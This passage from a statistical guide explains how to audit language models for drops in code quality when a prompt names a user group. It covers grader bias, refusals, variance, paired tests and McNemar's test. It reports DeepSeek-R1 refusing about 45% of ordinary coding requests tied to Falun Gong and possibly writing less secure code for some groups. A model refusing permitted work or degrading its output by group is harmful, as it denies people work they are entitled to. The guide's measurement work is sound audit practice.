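An auditor can't rely on the grader's explanations to reveal bias. In the same study, age affected the graders' judgments but almost never appeared in their explanations. One grader mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations but showed no consistent preference. The auditor should also repeat the swap test whenever the grader changes, because *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on student selection in which the size and even the direction of bias changed between model versions.

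The auditor can hide the group from the grader by removing the description of the user or customer and providing only the task and the code. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether its grader saw the trigger words. Even without the description, the output often reveals the group. Gupta and colleagues found greetings in most of Gemini's responses, and 32.5% of its final responses contained text in the user's native language. A script should extract the code and remove comments, greetings and names that identify the group. It has to process the neutral outputs in the same way, or the grader could recognise the group outputs by their missing comments.

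Masking has limits, because naming a group may also change the style of the code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that model graders typically favour programs with longer variable names and with comments that claim authority or correctness. If a model writes shorter variable names for one group, its code may get lower scores even if it works just as well.

Style is even harder to remove from prose. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o inferred from unlabelled essays whether the writer was a native speaker, with 75% to 87% accuracy when it gave a guess. In some sets of essays, its scoring error for non-native speakers was larger when it guessed correctly. An auditor scoring text should therefore mask the names and still have humans grade a sample from every group.

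### Correcting the estimate with human labels

The simplest correction solves the equation for the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this formula, which dates from 1978, and add an interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. For one grader with error rates of 10% and 30%, they needed about 200 labels to make the interval for a single rate narrower than 10 points. They argue that the correction still works when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the audit, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

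That condition can easily fail. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied the correction to 35 accuracy figures, and 30 came out above 100%. The labelled outputs were harder to judge than those behind the 35 figures, so the measured error rates were too high. CrowdStrike's 85 labels may have the same problem. By the arithmetic above, the annotator rated between 36% and 49% of those outputs vulnerable, well above DeepSeek-R1's 19%, so the sample may have come largely from other models or prompts.

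A safer method uses separate human labels for each prompt:

corrected share = human share in the labelled sample + λ × (grader's share in all outputs − grader's share in the labelled sample)

When the grader is poor, the weight λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. This method, PPI++, was the most reliable of those Fiedler tested. In the biology comparison, it got the direction of the gap right but overestimated its size, at 14.9 points.

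Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on human preferences between chatbot answers. For every grader, using the human labels alone would have given a less variable estimate than using them to correct the grader. Graders are more useful for measuring the gap between two prompts, provided their errors are the same for both. Splitting 85 human labels between two prompts would give a standard error of about 9 points, compared with 4.6 for CrowdStrike's 500 machine-graded outputs after correction.

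### Refusals

Some outputs can't be graded because the model wrote no code, as with the 45% of Falun Gong requests that DeepSeek-R1 refused. CrowdStrike found that the model often drew up a detailed plan before refusing, so it wasn't simply unable to do these tasks. The company doesn't say how it scored the refusals.

At that rate, only about 138 of 250 outputs remain, and they may come from an unrepresentative set of tasks. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with 35% of programs vulnerable, and half are easy, with 5%. The overall rate is 20%. If the model refuses 90% of the hard requests and none of the easy ones, the rate among its answers falls to 7.7%. The group appears to get much safer code, although the model's code is no safer on any task. Comparing the two prompts only on tasks where both gave answers removes most of this distortion, but the model may still refuse selectively within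 a task.

How the auditor counts refusals can decide the result. In a hypothetical audit, the neutral prompt produces 50 vulnerable programs out of 250. The group prompt produces 112 refusals and 138 programs, of which 33 are vulnerable.

| Treatment of refusals | Failure rate for the group | Difference from neutral | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 33/138 = 23.9% | +3.9 points | −4.8 to 12.6 |
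| Count them as failures | 145/250 = 58.0% | +38.0 points | 30.1 to 45.9 |
| Assume all would have been secure | 33/250 = 13.2% | −6.8 points | −13.3 to −0.3 |

Refusals should count as failures if the question is whether a user gets secure, usable code. Excluding them comes closer to measuring whether the code that users do receive is worse, which matters because users notice a refusal but not a hidden flaw. An auditor should report the refusal rate separately, along with the failure rate calculated both with and without refusals.

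The last two rows are also the best and worst cases for the refused requests. They are 45 points apart, which is the share of missing outputs. If both prompts have missing outputs, the distance is the sum of the two shares. These bounds are therefore of little use when many requests are refused, but they work well when only 1% of outputs are missing.

A careless script would also accidentally score every refusal as perfectly secure, because a static analyser finds no flaws in an empty file. Andročec handled a similar problem well. Eight applications failed to start, which kept some scanners from testing them, and he reported how many came from each prompt and in which direction the missing data would bias the result.

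### The missing answers from GPT-OSS-120B

Missing answers also affect GPT-OSS-120B's apparent gains under all 18 user descriptions in the audit by Gupta and colleagues. The model often ran out of tokens (word fragments) while reasoning, even after the team raised the limit from 16,384 to 64,000. Of 20,045 outputs, 6,890 failed at first. Retries recovered 2,962, and the team excluded the other 3,928, three-quarters of which were on hard problems.

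The losses were uneven. The neutral prompt lost 275 answers out of 1,055, and the descriptions lost between 177 and 228 each.

Although the paper describes these outputs as excluded, its accuracy figures seem to count them as failures. The neutral prompt's 36.68% equals 387 passes out of 1,055 problems, and no whole number of passes out of the 780 completed answers gives that percentage. The maintainability comparison, by contrast, uses only completed answers. Recalculating accuracy from the published counts gives:

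| Treatment of missing answers | Neutral prompt | Average of 18 descriptions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 36.68% | 41.24% | +4.56 |
| Leave them out | 49.62% | 51.06% | +1.44 |
| Best and worst cases | 36.68% to 62.75% | 41.24% to 60.47% | −21.51 to +23.79 |

Counting only completed answers removes about two-thirds of the advantage. The largest remaining gap for any single description is 2.4 points, about one standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent.

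However, the smaller figure is probably too low. The neutral prompt lost more answers, mostly on hard problems, so its completed answers probably cover an easier set. Missing answers also don't seem to explain the whole difference. With the description of a senior woman from Brazil, the model completed 47 more answers than with the neutral prompt and solved 42 more problems. For the extra answers alone to explain that gain, about 89% of them would have had to be correct, compared with about half of completed answers overall.

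The best-supported interpretation is that GPT-OSS-120B finished within the limit more often when the prompt described a user. That helps anyone working under the same limit, but it is weak evidence that the model's finished code was more correct. A better test would use the problem-by-problem results to compare correctness only on problems that the model completed under both prompts.

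## Measuring how much outputs vary before the audit

The hypothetical audit of 400 tasks assumed a standard deviation of 20 points. A real auditor has to measure this figure for the model and tasks in question, because noisier scores call for a larger audit. The usual method is a pilot, which is a small trial run before the main audit. The pilot should also show where the variation comes from, because each source needs a different remedy:

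| Source | What varies | What reduces its effect on the estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Some tasks fail more often than others under any prompt | Using the same tasks for both prompts |
| Sampling variance | Repeats of the same prompt get different scores | More repeats or more tasks |
| Task-by-group variation | Naming the group lowers quality more on some tasks than on others | More tasks |
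| Prompt wording | Two sentences that name the same group give different results | More wordings |
| Model version or host | The same model name gives different results at another time or from another company | Keeping both fixed |

Auditors can easily overlook variation caused by wording. If an auditor adds "for a bank in Tibet" to every task, any odd effect of that phrase shifts the results on all the tasks together, and adding more tasks or repeats won't average it out.

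### What repeats can reduce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard deviation) into two parts. Every task has a mean score, which is what the model would average over endless repeats. The variance between task means reflects how much tasks differ in difficulty. The variance within tasks is the sampling variance, averaged over the tasks. With n tasks and K repeats of each:

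variance of the average score = (variance between task means + variance within tasks / K) / n

Extra repeats shrink only the contribution from variance within tasks, while extra tasks also shrink the contribution from variance between tasks. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. The variance between task means is then 1/12 and the variance within tasks is 1/6. Two repeats per task cut the total by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

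The same split works for the difference between two prompts. Task difficulty cancels because both prompts use the same tasks, and the variation that remains between tasks is the task-by-group variation:

variance of the estimated drop = (task-by-group variation + 2 × sampling variance / K) / n

The formula includes a factor of 2 because both prompts have sampling variance, assumed here to be equal. Suppose naming Tibet makes code worse for database tasks and has no effect on other tasks. With more repeats, the auditor can measure the drop on each task more precisely, but can't learn how often new tasks would behave like the database ones. The task-by-group variation drops out of the formula if the auditor cares only about the tasks in the audit, but most audits are meant to support conclusions about users' future requests.

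### How much repeated outputs differ

Models can write very different programs for the same prompt. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 programming problems to GPT-3.5 five times. In their three problem sets, 75.76%, 51.00% and 47.56% of problems had no test on which all five programs gave the same output. This measure is strict, since one odd program in five breaks the agreement. A more useful result for auditors is that, on 39.63% of the problems in one set, at least one program passed every test and at least one other failed every test.

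Newer systems still vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by AI agents to fix real software bugs. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation between runs was over 1.5 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis found that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. The 1.5-point standard deviation alone gives these figures (2.8 × 1.5 × √(2/9) is about 2), so the analysis seems to leave out variation between tasks. If so, these run counts apply only to tests on the same 500 bugs, not to new ones.

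The amount of variation between runs also differs by model. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents build and update web applications, ran several models three times each. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and about 0.025 for two of the company's other models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. An auditor therefore can't safely use one model's standard deviation for another. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the grades are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to about six times it.

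*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, by Sida Wang of Meta, offers a rule of thumb for pass-or-fail tests with one output per task. When two models have a similar success rate p, the variance of their difference on a task is roughly p × (1 − p). In the LiveCodeBench audit by Gupta and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was 67.58%, so the rule gives a variance of 0.219 and a standard error of 1.44 points over 1,055 problems. For the description of a junior, non-binary developer from India, the published counts give a variance of 0.110 and a standard error of 1.02 points. An auditor who relied on the rule would have planned for about twice as many problems as necessary.

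Those counts can't show where the variation came from, because each prompt was run only once. The neutral prompt and the description had different results on 118 problems, but nobody knows how many results would have differed between two neutral runs. Wang found that sampling variance usually exceeds variation between tasks when two models are compared on the same test. When the two models had started from the same training checkpoint, the standard error due to tasks was about a sixth of that due to sampling. A group audit compares a model with itself, so it may follow this pattern, and repeated runs would then help a great deal. But Wang studied only tests with right and wrong answers, so an auditor who grades letters or essays has even more reason to run a pilot.

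### Why lowering the temperature is a poor cure

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Miller advises against setting it to zero to remove sampling variance. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and its chance of being right varies evenly across questions from 0% to 100%. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always passes a question it used to get right 60% of the time and always fails one it used to get right 40% of the time.

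Suppose tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each task always gives its more likely result at temperature zero. Moving to temperature zero then removes the variance within tasks, which averages 1/6, but triples the variance between task means from 1/12 to 1/4. With one output per task, the total variance is 1/4 before and after the change, and at temperature zero the auditor can no longer reduce it by repeating tasks. The average score can change too. If the chances of success are spread evenly from one-third to 1, moving to temperature zero raises the average from 67% to 75%.

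Miller's example is about the score under a single prompt. When an auditor compares two prompts on the same tasks, much of the variance between task means cancels, so a low temperature could in principle help, though the available measurements are not encouraging. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that, on a test of reasoning about short programs, total noise in comparisons between models was about the same at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8. Most of the noise came from the choice of tasks at 0.2 and from sampling at 0.8.

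A low temperature can also distort the drop. Suppose naming a group lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 55% on one true-or-false question and from 52% to 48% on another. At temperature zero, the first drop disappears and the second becomes a fall from 100% to 0%.

Outputs can still differ at temperature zero. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues at that setting, between 18.29% and 43.64% of problems had no test on which all five programs agreed. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, which also persisted at temperature zero. An auditor should therefore use whatever temperature the model's users get.

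### Running a pilot

A pilot for a group audit can follow these steps:

1. Choose about 50 tasks at random from the pool that the main audit will use.
2. Send the neutral prompt ten times for each task, with a new conversation each time.
3. Run a same-prompt comparison. Split each task's ten outputs at random into two sets of five, and compare the sets as if one came from a group prompt.
4. Send one or two group prompts ten times for each task. Add a few new neutral outputs, to check that the model hasn't changed since step 2.
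5. Estimate the sampling variance first, then subtract its contribution from the variation between tasks.

Suppose the pilot checks code for security flaws and 20% of the neutral outputs are vulnerable. For a task with two vulnerable outputs in ten, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 10/9 = 0.178. (The factor 10/9 corrects for the small number of repeats.) A task whose outputs are all secure has a variance of zero. In this made-up pilot, the average over all 50 tasks is 0.060. The variance of the 50 neutral failure rates is 0.106, and the variance of the 50 differences between the group prompt and the neutral prompt is 0.022. Sampling inflates both of these figures, so the auditor has to subtract its share:

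| Component | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variance | Average variance within tasks | 0.060 |
| Task difficulty | 0.106 − 0.060/10 | 0.100 |
| Task-by-group variation | 0.022 − 2 × 0.060/10 | 0.010 |

Without the subtraction, the task-by-group variation would look more than twice as large as it is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* tested the same subtraction on a mathematics benchmark with five answers per question. Omitting the subtraction produced errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

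The estimated task-by-group variation of 0.010 means the effect of naming the group has a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks. This is the least certain of the three estimates. If the 50 differences are normally distributed, its 95% interval runs from about 0.003 to 0.022. A cautious auditor would plan the main audit around a figure in the upper half of that range.

The same-prompt comparison shows how large a gap chance alone can produce. The standard error of the gap here is √(2 × 0.060 / 5 / 50), or 2.2 points, so about one random split in 20 will show a gap of more than 4.3 points between two sets of neutral outputs. Chance could therefore easily produce a 3-point gap between a group prompt and the neutral prompt with the same number of outputs. The two neutral sets must not share any outputs, or the comparison will underestimate the noise. If new neutral outputs differ from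 the old ones by much more than chance allows, something other than sampling has changed, such as the grader or the model.

The auditor should calculate the variance from the results for each task, not from the average score of each run. Wang simulated 100 tasks with five repeats each and estimated the sampling variance both ways. The estimate from the five run averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the task results. If Gupta and colleagues compared average scores when they decided that a single run was enough, their evidence was weak, because the average can stay the same when some problems switch from pass to fail and others switch from fail to pass.

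A pilot of this size can't establish whether there is a drop. Its standard error for the drop is √(0.022/50), or 2.1 points, which gives a minimum detectable effect of about 6 points. The main audit should be designed to detect the smallest effect of interest, not the drop observed in the pilot. Two wordings for the same group can show a large wording effect, but they are too few to measure how much results vary between wordings.

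### Counting repeats as independent trials

The pilot produced 500 outputs for each prompt, drawn from 50 tasks. Miller warns against treating such outputs as independent trials, because repeats of the same task tend to resemble each other. The standard error of the 20% neutral failure rate should therefore be calculated from the variance between the 50 task averages, which gives √(0.106/50), or 4.6 points. Treating the 500 outputs as independent would understate it as √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points.

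The design effect is the factor by which such resemblance increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × ρ

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between tasks. For the neutral failure rate, ρ is 0.100/0.160 = 0.625, and the design effect with ten repeats per task is 6.6. The 500 outputs therefore estimate the rate about as precisely as 75 independent outputs would.

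The design effect is much smaller for the drop because task difficulty cancels. The variance of a single difference between a group output and a neutral output is 0.010 + 2 × 0.060 = 0.130. Only 0.010 of this is variance between tasks, so ρ is 0.077 and the design effect is 1.7. An auditor who ignored the design effect would still calculate a standard error of 1.6 points instead of 2.1. If naming the group helped on some tasks and hurt equally on others, that auditor would wrongly declare an average change about 13% of the time instead of 5%. If naming the group had no effect on any task, ρ would be zero and the false alarm rate would stay at 5%.

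Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, tested whether models edit R programs more accurately when a reviewer's comments quote the relevant lines than when the comments form a plain list. Seven models each did 36 tasks 13 times in both formats, giving 468 pairs of outputs per model. The design effects for the differences between formats ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. At 12.4, the 468 pairs provide about as much information as 38 independent pairs, barely more than the 36 tasks.

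With the task as the unit of analysis, the minimum detectable effects for correctness ranged from about 3 to 21 points, depending on the model. Treating the pairs as independent would have understated the 21 points as about 6. Lamberti made this mistake in his pilot calculation. The pilot had only one repeat per task for each model and format, so he couldn't separate sampling variance from variation between tasks. He acknowledges that the planned power doesn't apply to his final analysis, and that more tasks would have increased the power but more repeats would not have.

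His largest design effect probably overstates the problem for a typical group audit. It came from a model that gained nothing from the quoted lines on short programs but gained 83 points on one class of long ones. Naming a nationality is unlikely to have such an uneven effect, although it might if a model wrote worse code for a group in only one area, such as cryptography.

Tasks can resemble each other too. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when he accounted for the grouping of questions by passage. An auditor who writes five versions of the same password exercise should therefore treat them as one cluster, not as five independent tasks.

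### Differences between hosts and versions

A pilot's results apply only to the version of the model it tested and to the company or computer that ran it. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) sent 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service, to a copy on Amazon's cloud and to six other systems. A grading model scored the answers for evasion and censorship on a ten-point scale. DeepSeek's own version typically scored 6 points further from its peers than the other systems did. The copy on Amazon's cloud didn't stand out, and neither version stood out on 100 politically sensitive questions about the United States.

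The study measured answers to political questions, not the quality of code, and used one answer per question. It also doesn't show that all of DeepSeek-R1's unusual behaviour comes from the company's service, since the refusals CrowdStrike recorded came from the open model. But it means we can't assume that audit results from one host apply to another.

Software settings can matter as much as the host. Lamberti ran five models on his own computer with a program that cut off long prompts by default, so on the longest tasks most of the code never reached the models. At first, one of the five models benefited significantly from the quoted lines. After he fixed the setting and repeated the affected runs, four did, with gains of 9 to 31 points.

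Model updates are another risk. Some of Lamberti's early requests for Claude Sonnet went to version 4.6 instead of version 5, because the short name he used pointed to the older model at the time. On the same tasks, quoting the relevant lines shortened the older model's answers by 8% and the newer model's by 43%. Comparing both formats on the same tasks would not have removed this difference between versions, because the update changed the size of the effect and not just the overall length of the answers.

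An auditor should therefore record the exact version, host and settings, and send the neutral and group prompts in mixed order during the main audit. Repeating some neutral prompts at the end can reveal a change during the audit, but only a fairly large one. Lamberti repeated 72 requests after three months and found no change in answer length, but he estimates that the check could have missed a shift of up to about 30%.

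## Choosing between paired and unpaired tests

An auditor who sends the same tasks under both prompts can analyse the scores in two ways. An unpaired test compares the average neutral score with the average group score and ignores which task each score came from. A paired test takes the difference between the two scores on each task, then averages those differences. If no outputs are missing, both tests give the same estimate of the drop. The paired test usually has a much smaller standard error, so it can detect smaller drops from the same outputs.

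### How pairing removes task difficulty

Let A be the neutral prompt's score on a randomly chosen task and B the group prompt's score on the same task. The variance of the difference is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together. An unpaired test uses only Var(A) + Var(B), as if the scores came from unrelated tasks. A paired test also subtracts the covariance term.

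The two outputs come from separate conversations, so their random variation is independent and the covariance comes entirely from the task means. These means move together because a problem's difficulty affects scores whether or not the prompt mentions Tibet. Miller shows that pairing therefore lowers the variance of the estimated drop over n tasks by 2 × Cov(task means) / n.

In Miller's example, two models' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have no sampling variance and have a correlation of 0.5. Each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so pairing cuts the variance per task by half, from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller gives 1/9 and a reduction of a third, which don't follow from his figures. A group audit runs the same model on the same tasks twice, so the two sets of task means should be more highly correlated than those of two different models.

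In the made-up pilot from the previous section, the task means had a variance of 0.100, the sampling variance was 0.060, and the task-by-group variation was 0.010. If the task means vary as much under the group prompt as under the neutral prompt, the covariance between the two sets of means is (2 × 0.100 − 0.010) / 2 = 0.095.

| Outputs per prompt on each task | Unpaired variance per task | Paired variance per task | Reduction |
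|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.130 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.212 | 0.022 | 90% |

Pairing helps more with ten repeats because averaging over them removes most of the sampling variance, which leaves differences in task difficulty as the main source of noise in the unpaired comparison.

### When pairing gains little or is lost

Pairing helps little when the tasks are easy and the few failures are mostly random. Suppose the model fails 10% of the time on half the tasks and never fails on the other half. The variance of the failure rates across tasks is 0.0025, compared with 0.0475 for a single output, so pairing cuts the variance by about 5%. If the model failed 5% of the time on every task, pairing would not reduce the variance at all.

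Pairing would also do almost no harm. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it can increase the variance if the two sets of scores are negatively correlated. In a group audit, that would mean that tasks that are hard under the neutral prompt tend to be easy under the group prompt, which seems very unlikely.

An auditor who gives each group different tasks can't use a paired test. CrowdStrike did this when it compared a Uyghur community's website with a football fan club's. Readers can't run a paired test either if a publication reports only averages. *evalci* includes a reanalysis of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions, for which only each model's overall accuracy was public. In an unpaired test, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. A paired test might have found that some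 of them were, so an audit should publish its results for each task.

Missing outputs break up pairs too. In the audit by Gupta and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B gave no usable answer to 275 of the 1,055 problems under the neutral prompt and to 215 under the prompt describing a junior man from India. Between 565 and 780 problems therefore have an answer under both prompts, depending on how much the two sets of missing answers overlap. A paired test on completed answers can use only those problems, which are probably easier than the rest. An unpaired test keeps every completed answer but compares two different sets of problems.

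### The matching debate in hiring audits

Sociologists and economists faced the same choice when they began testing employers for discrimination. Researchers send employers applications from fictitious candidates who differ in one respect, such as race or a criminal record. Each employer receives a pair of these applications in a matched audit and only one in an unmatched audit.

The power of a matched audit depends on how often employers treat the two candidates alike. *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies* (Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson, 2016) warns that researchers can rarely know this in advance. *To Match or Not to Match?* (2018), by the same researchers, also considers how the limited number of employers, the budget and the risk that an employer notices the test affect the choice between matched and unmatched designs.

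Lahey and Beasley (2016), in *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies*, accept that matching greatly increases power in small studies, but they object that an employer who sees both candidates may compare them directly, which probably reduces the measured discrimination. They add that sending several fictitious candidates can change an employer's view of the whole applicant pool.

These objections mostly don't apply when the subject is a language model. If the auditor starts a new conversation for each prompt and turns off any memory feature, the model has no access to the other version. The auditor can therefore get the precision of matching without its main drawback.

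Lahey and Beasley's warning about using too few templates does apply to AI audits. Early matched audits often used just a few, perhaps eight, so their results applied only to candidates like those in the templates. An AI audit with 20 tasks may measure the drop on those tasks precisely but reveal little about other work.

Researchers can also combine paired and unpaired designs. *Criminal records and college admissions* (2019) sent US colleges pairs of applications from candidates of the same race, one of whom had a felony conviction. Race varied only between pairs, so only the comparison by criminal record benefited from matching. An AI auditor could similarly run a neutral prompt on every task, plus a prompt naming Tibet on half the tasks and one naming India on the other half. Each group's drop would be a paired estimate, but the comparison between Tibet and India would be noisier because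 it would rest on different tasks.

### McNemar's test for single pass-or-fail outputs

When each prompt has one pass-or-fail output per task, the standard paired test is McNemar's. The largest drop that Gupta and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro came with the description of a junior, non-binary developer from India. The published counts and pass rates give the full results for the 1,055 problems:

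| | Passed with the description | Failed with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with the neutral prompt | 635 | 78 |
| Failed with the neutral prompt | 40 | 302 |

On 937 problems the two prompts had the same result, which is no evidence for a change in either direction. The other 118 are discordant pairs, meaning that the model succeeded under one prompt and failed under the other. If the description made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 59 would favour each prompt. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

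z = (78 − 40) / √(78 + 40) = 38 / √118 = 3.50

This corresponds to a p-value of 0.00047. Gupta and colleagues report 0.00066 because they use a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the 38 before dividing. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compared several versions of the test and found that the continuity correction considerably reduces power, as does the exact version, which uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the normal curve. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, is a better choice for small samples. Both Gupta and colleagues and *evalci* use the exact version below 25 discordant pairs and the continuity correction above that. The choice did not affect the conclusions here. Without the correction, the next-lowest p-value would have fallen from 0.011 to 0.008, which is still too high to be significant after adjusting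 for 18 comparisons.

The counts also show how much pairing gained. The variance of the difference on one problem is the share of discordant pairs minus the square of the drop:

paired standard error = √((118/1055 − 0.036²) / 1055) = 1.02 points

unpaired standard error = √((0.676 × 0.324 + 0.640 × 0.360) / 1055) = 2.06 points

The minimum detectable effect for one comparison is 2.8 times the standard error, or about 2.9 points with pairing and 5.8 without it. In an unpaired test, the largest drop in the audit, 3.6 points, would have had a p-value of 0.08 and so would not have been significant on its own. An unpaired audit would have needed about four times as many outputs per prompt to match the paired test's precision.

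The net loss of 38 problems would have been stronger or weaker evidence with a different number of discordant pairs:

| Passed only with the neutral prompt | Passed only with the description | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0 | 6.2 | below 0.000001 |
| 78 | 40 | 3.5 | 0.0005 |
| 238 | 200 | 1.8 | 0.07 |

An AI auditor can run a pilot to address the uncertainty that worried Vuolo and colleagues. In the made-up pilot, the paired variance for single outputs is 0.130, so about 13% of tasks would be discordant.

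Even a description with almost no overall effect can produce many discordant pairs. The published figures imply that Gemini solved 57 problems only under the neutral prompt and 55 only under the description of a senior man from Spain. This suggests that most of the discordant pairs in the audit came from ordinary variation between outputs, although only repeated runs could confirm it.

Odds ratios calculated from discordant pairs are also often misread. Gupta and colleagues divide 40 by 78 to get an odds ratio of 0.51, and interpret it to mean that outputs for this description were about half as likely to succeed as to fail, relative to the neutral prompt. The 0.51 describes only the 118 discordant problems. Over all the problems, the pass rate fell from 67.6% to 64.0%, a relative decrease of about 5%. For GPT-OSS-120B, they interpret odds ratios of 1.8 to 3.0 to mean that correct solutions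 became 80% to 200% more likely. The largest measured increase was from 36.7% to 42.4%, a relative increase of about 16%.

### Averaging repeats before testing

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor with five repeats per prompt might match the first neutral output with the first group output, the second with the second, and so on, and enter five pairs per task. This violates the assumption because it counts repeats of the same task as independent trials.

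Medical researchers have met the same problem. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers with those of family members, and each pair of people answered several questions on a topic. The researchers used an adjusted form of McNemar's test by Durkalski and colleagues:

chi-square = (sum of d)² / (sum of d²)

In an audit, d would be the difference between the two prompts' pass rates on one task. The adjusted test therefore treats each task as one observation, however many repeats it has.

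The ordinary paired t-test does almost the same thing and also works for graded scores. The auditor averages the repeated scores for each prompt, subtracts one prompt's average from the other's on each task, and divides the mean difference by its standard error. The test assumes the tasks are independent. If some tasks form clusters, the auditor should use Miller's clustered formula, which adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them.

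These tests also rely on a normal or nearly normal curve, which can be a poor approximation in a small audit. Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of model evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. For a single model tested on 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, paired intervals for the difference between two models were also too narrow, as were intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results.

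If an auditor runs 30 tasks and both prompts have the same result on every one, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the audit had proved no drop. But even if the prompts gave different results on 10% of tasks in the long run, an auditor would see no differences in 30 tasks about 4% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, but the true values were drawn from the distribution the Bayesian method assumed, which gave it an advantage. When they changed the true values and kept the assumption, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the usual one.

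But their default is a poor fit for a group audit. It lets each success rate fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, independently of the other, so the expected gap before seeing any data is 33 points. Few auditors would expect naming a nationality to change quality by that much. The assumption usually matters little with several hundred tasks, and an audit for small drops needs that many anyway. An auditor should still check the number of discordant pairs, because 400 tasks with 3% discordance give only 12.

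### Permutation tests that swap labels within tasks

A permutation test calculates a p-value without assuming that the average difference follows a normal curve. For each task, a program flips a virtual coin and, on heads, swaps the neutral score with the group score. It then recalculates the average difference across all tasks, and repeats this process perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average. The test assumes that if naming the group made no difference, the two labels on each task would be interchangeable. For single pass-or-fail outputs, using every possible combination of swaps gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

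*evalci* checks every combination when there are 12 tasks or fewer. Very small audits can't reach significance with this method. Five tasks have 32 combinations, so even if the group's output is worse on all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.06.

An auditor who shuffles labels across tasks instead of within them loses the benefit of pairing, because differences in task difficulty add noise to the comparison. When each task is repeated, shuffling individual outputs within a task, as Eren and colleagues did, tests whether the label matters on any of the tasks in the audit. To test for an average drop on future tasks, the auditor should swap the labels on all of a task's repeats together. Otherwise the test doesn't account for how the label's effect varies between tasks, and it gives too many false positives.

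Too few shuffles can also hide a real drop. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(number of shuffles + 1), so with 200 shuffles it is about 0.005. That is too high to meet the 0.0028 threshold that Gupta and colleagues used for their strictest correction.

### Mixed models with task effects

A mixed model is a regression that treats the tasks as a random sample from a larger population. For a group audit, it has this form:

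score = average + group effect + task effect + task-specific group effect + sampling noise

The task effect represents difficulty, and the task-specific group effect lets the drop differ between tasks. If every task has the same number of repeats under both prompts, a paired t-test on task averages is simpler and gives practically the same result.

A mixed model is more useful when the data are uneven or have several overlapping sources of variation. For example, if an auditor uses the same four wordings for a group on every task, outputs that share a task will resemble each other, and so will outputs that share a wording. Lahey and Beasley explain that when groupings like these cross in résumé studies, standard clustering can handle only one of them, while mixed models can handle several.

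Such a model could also use the problems that GPT-OSS-120B completed under only one prompt. This requires assuming that, after accounting for the problem and the prompt, the missing answers would have been no better or worse than the completed ones. That assumption is doubtful when an answer is missing because GPT-OSS-120B ran out of space while still reasoning.

The most common mistake is to include the task effect but leave out the task-specific group effect. This makes the standard error too small, just as counting repeats as independent trials does. The standard model also assumes that task effects are unrelated to the prompt, so it can give a biased estimate if one group received harder tasks. For pass-or-fail results, auditors usually fit a logistic version, which gives an odds ratio. They should convert this to percentage points before comparing it with the smallest effect of interest.

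### The unpaired analysis of maintainability

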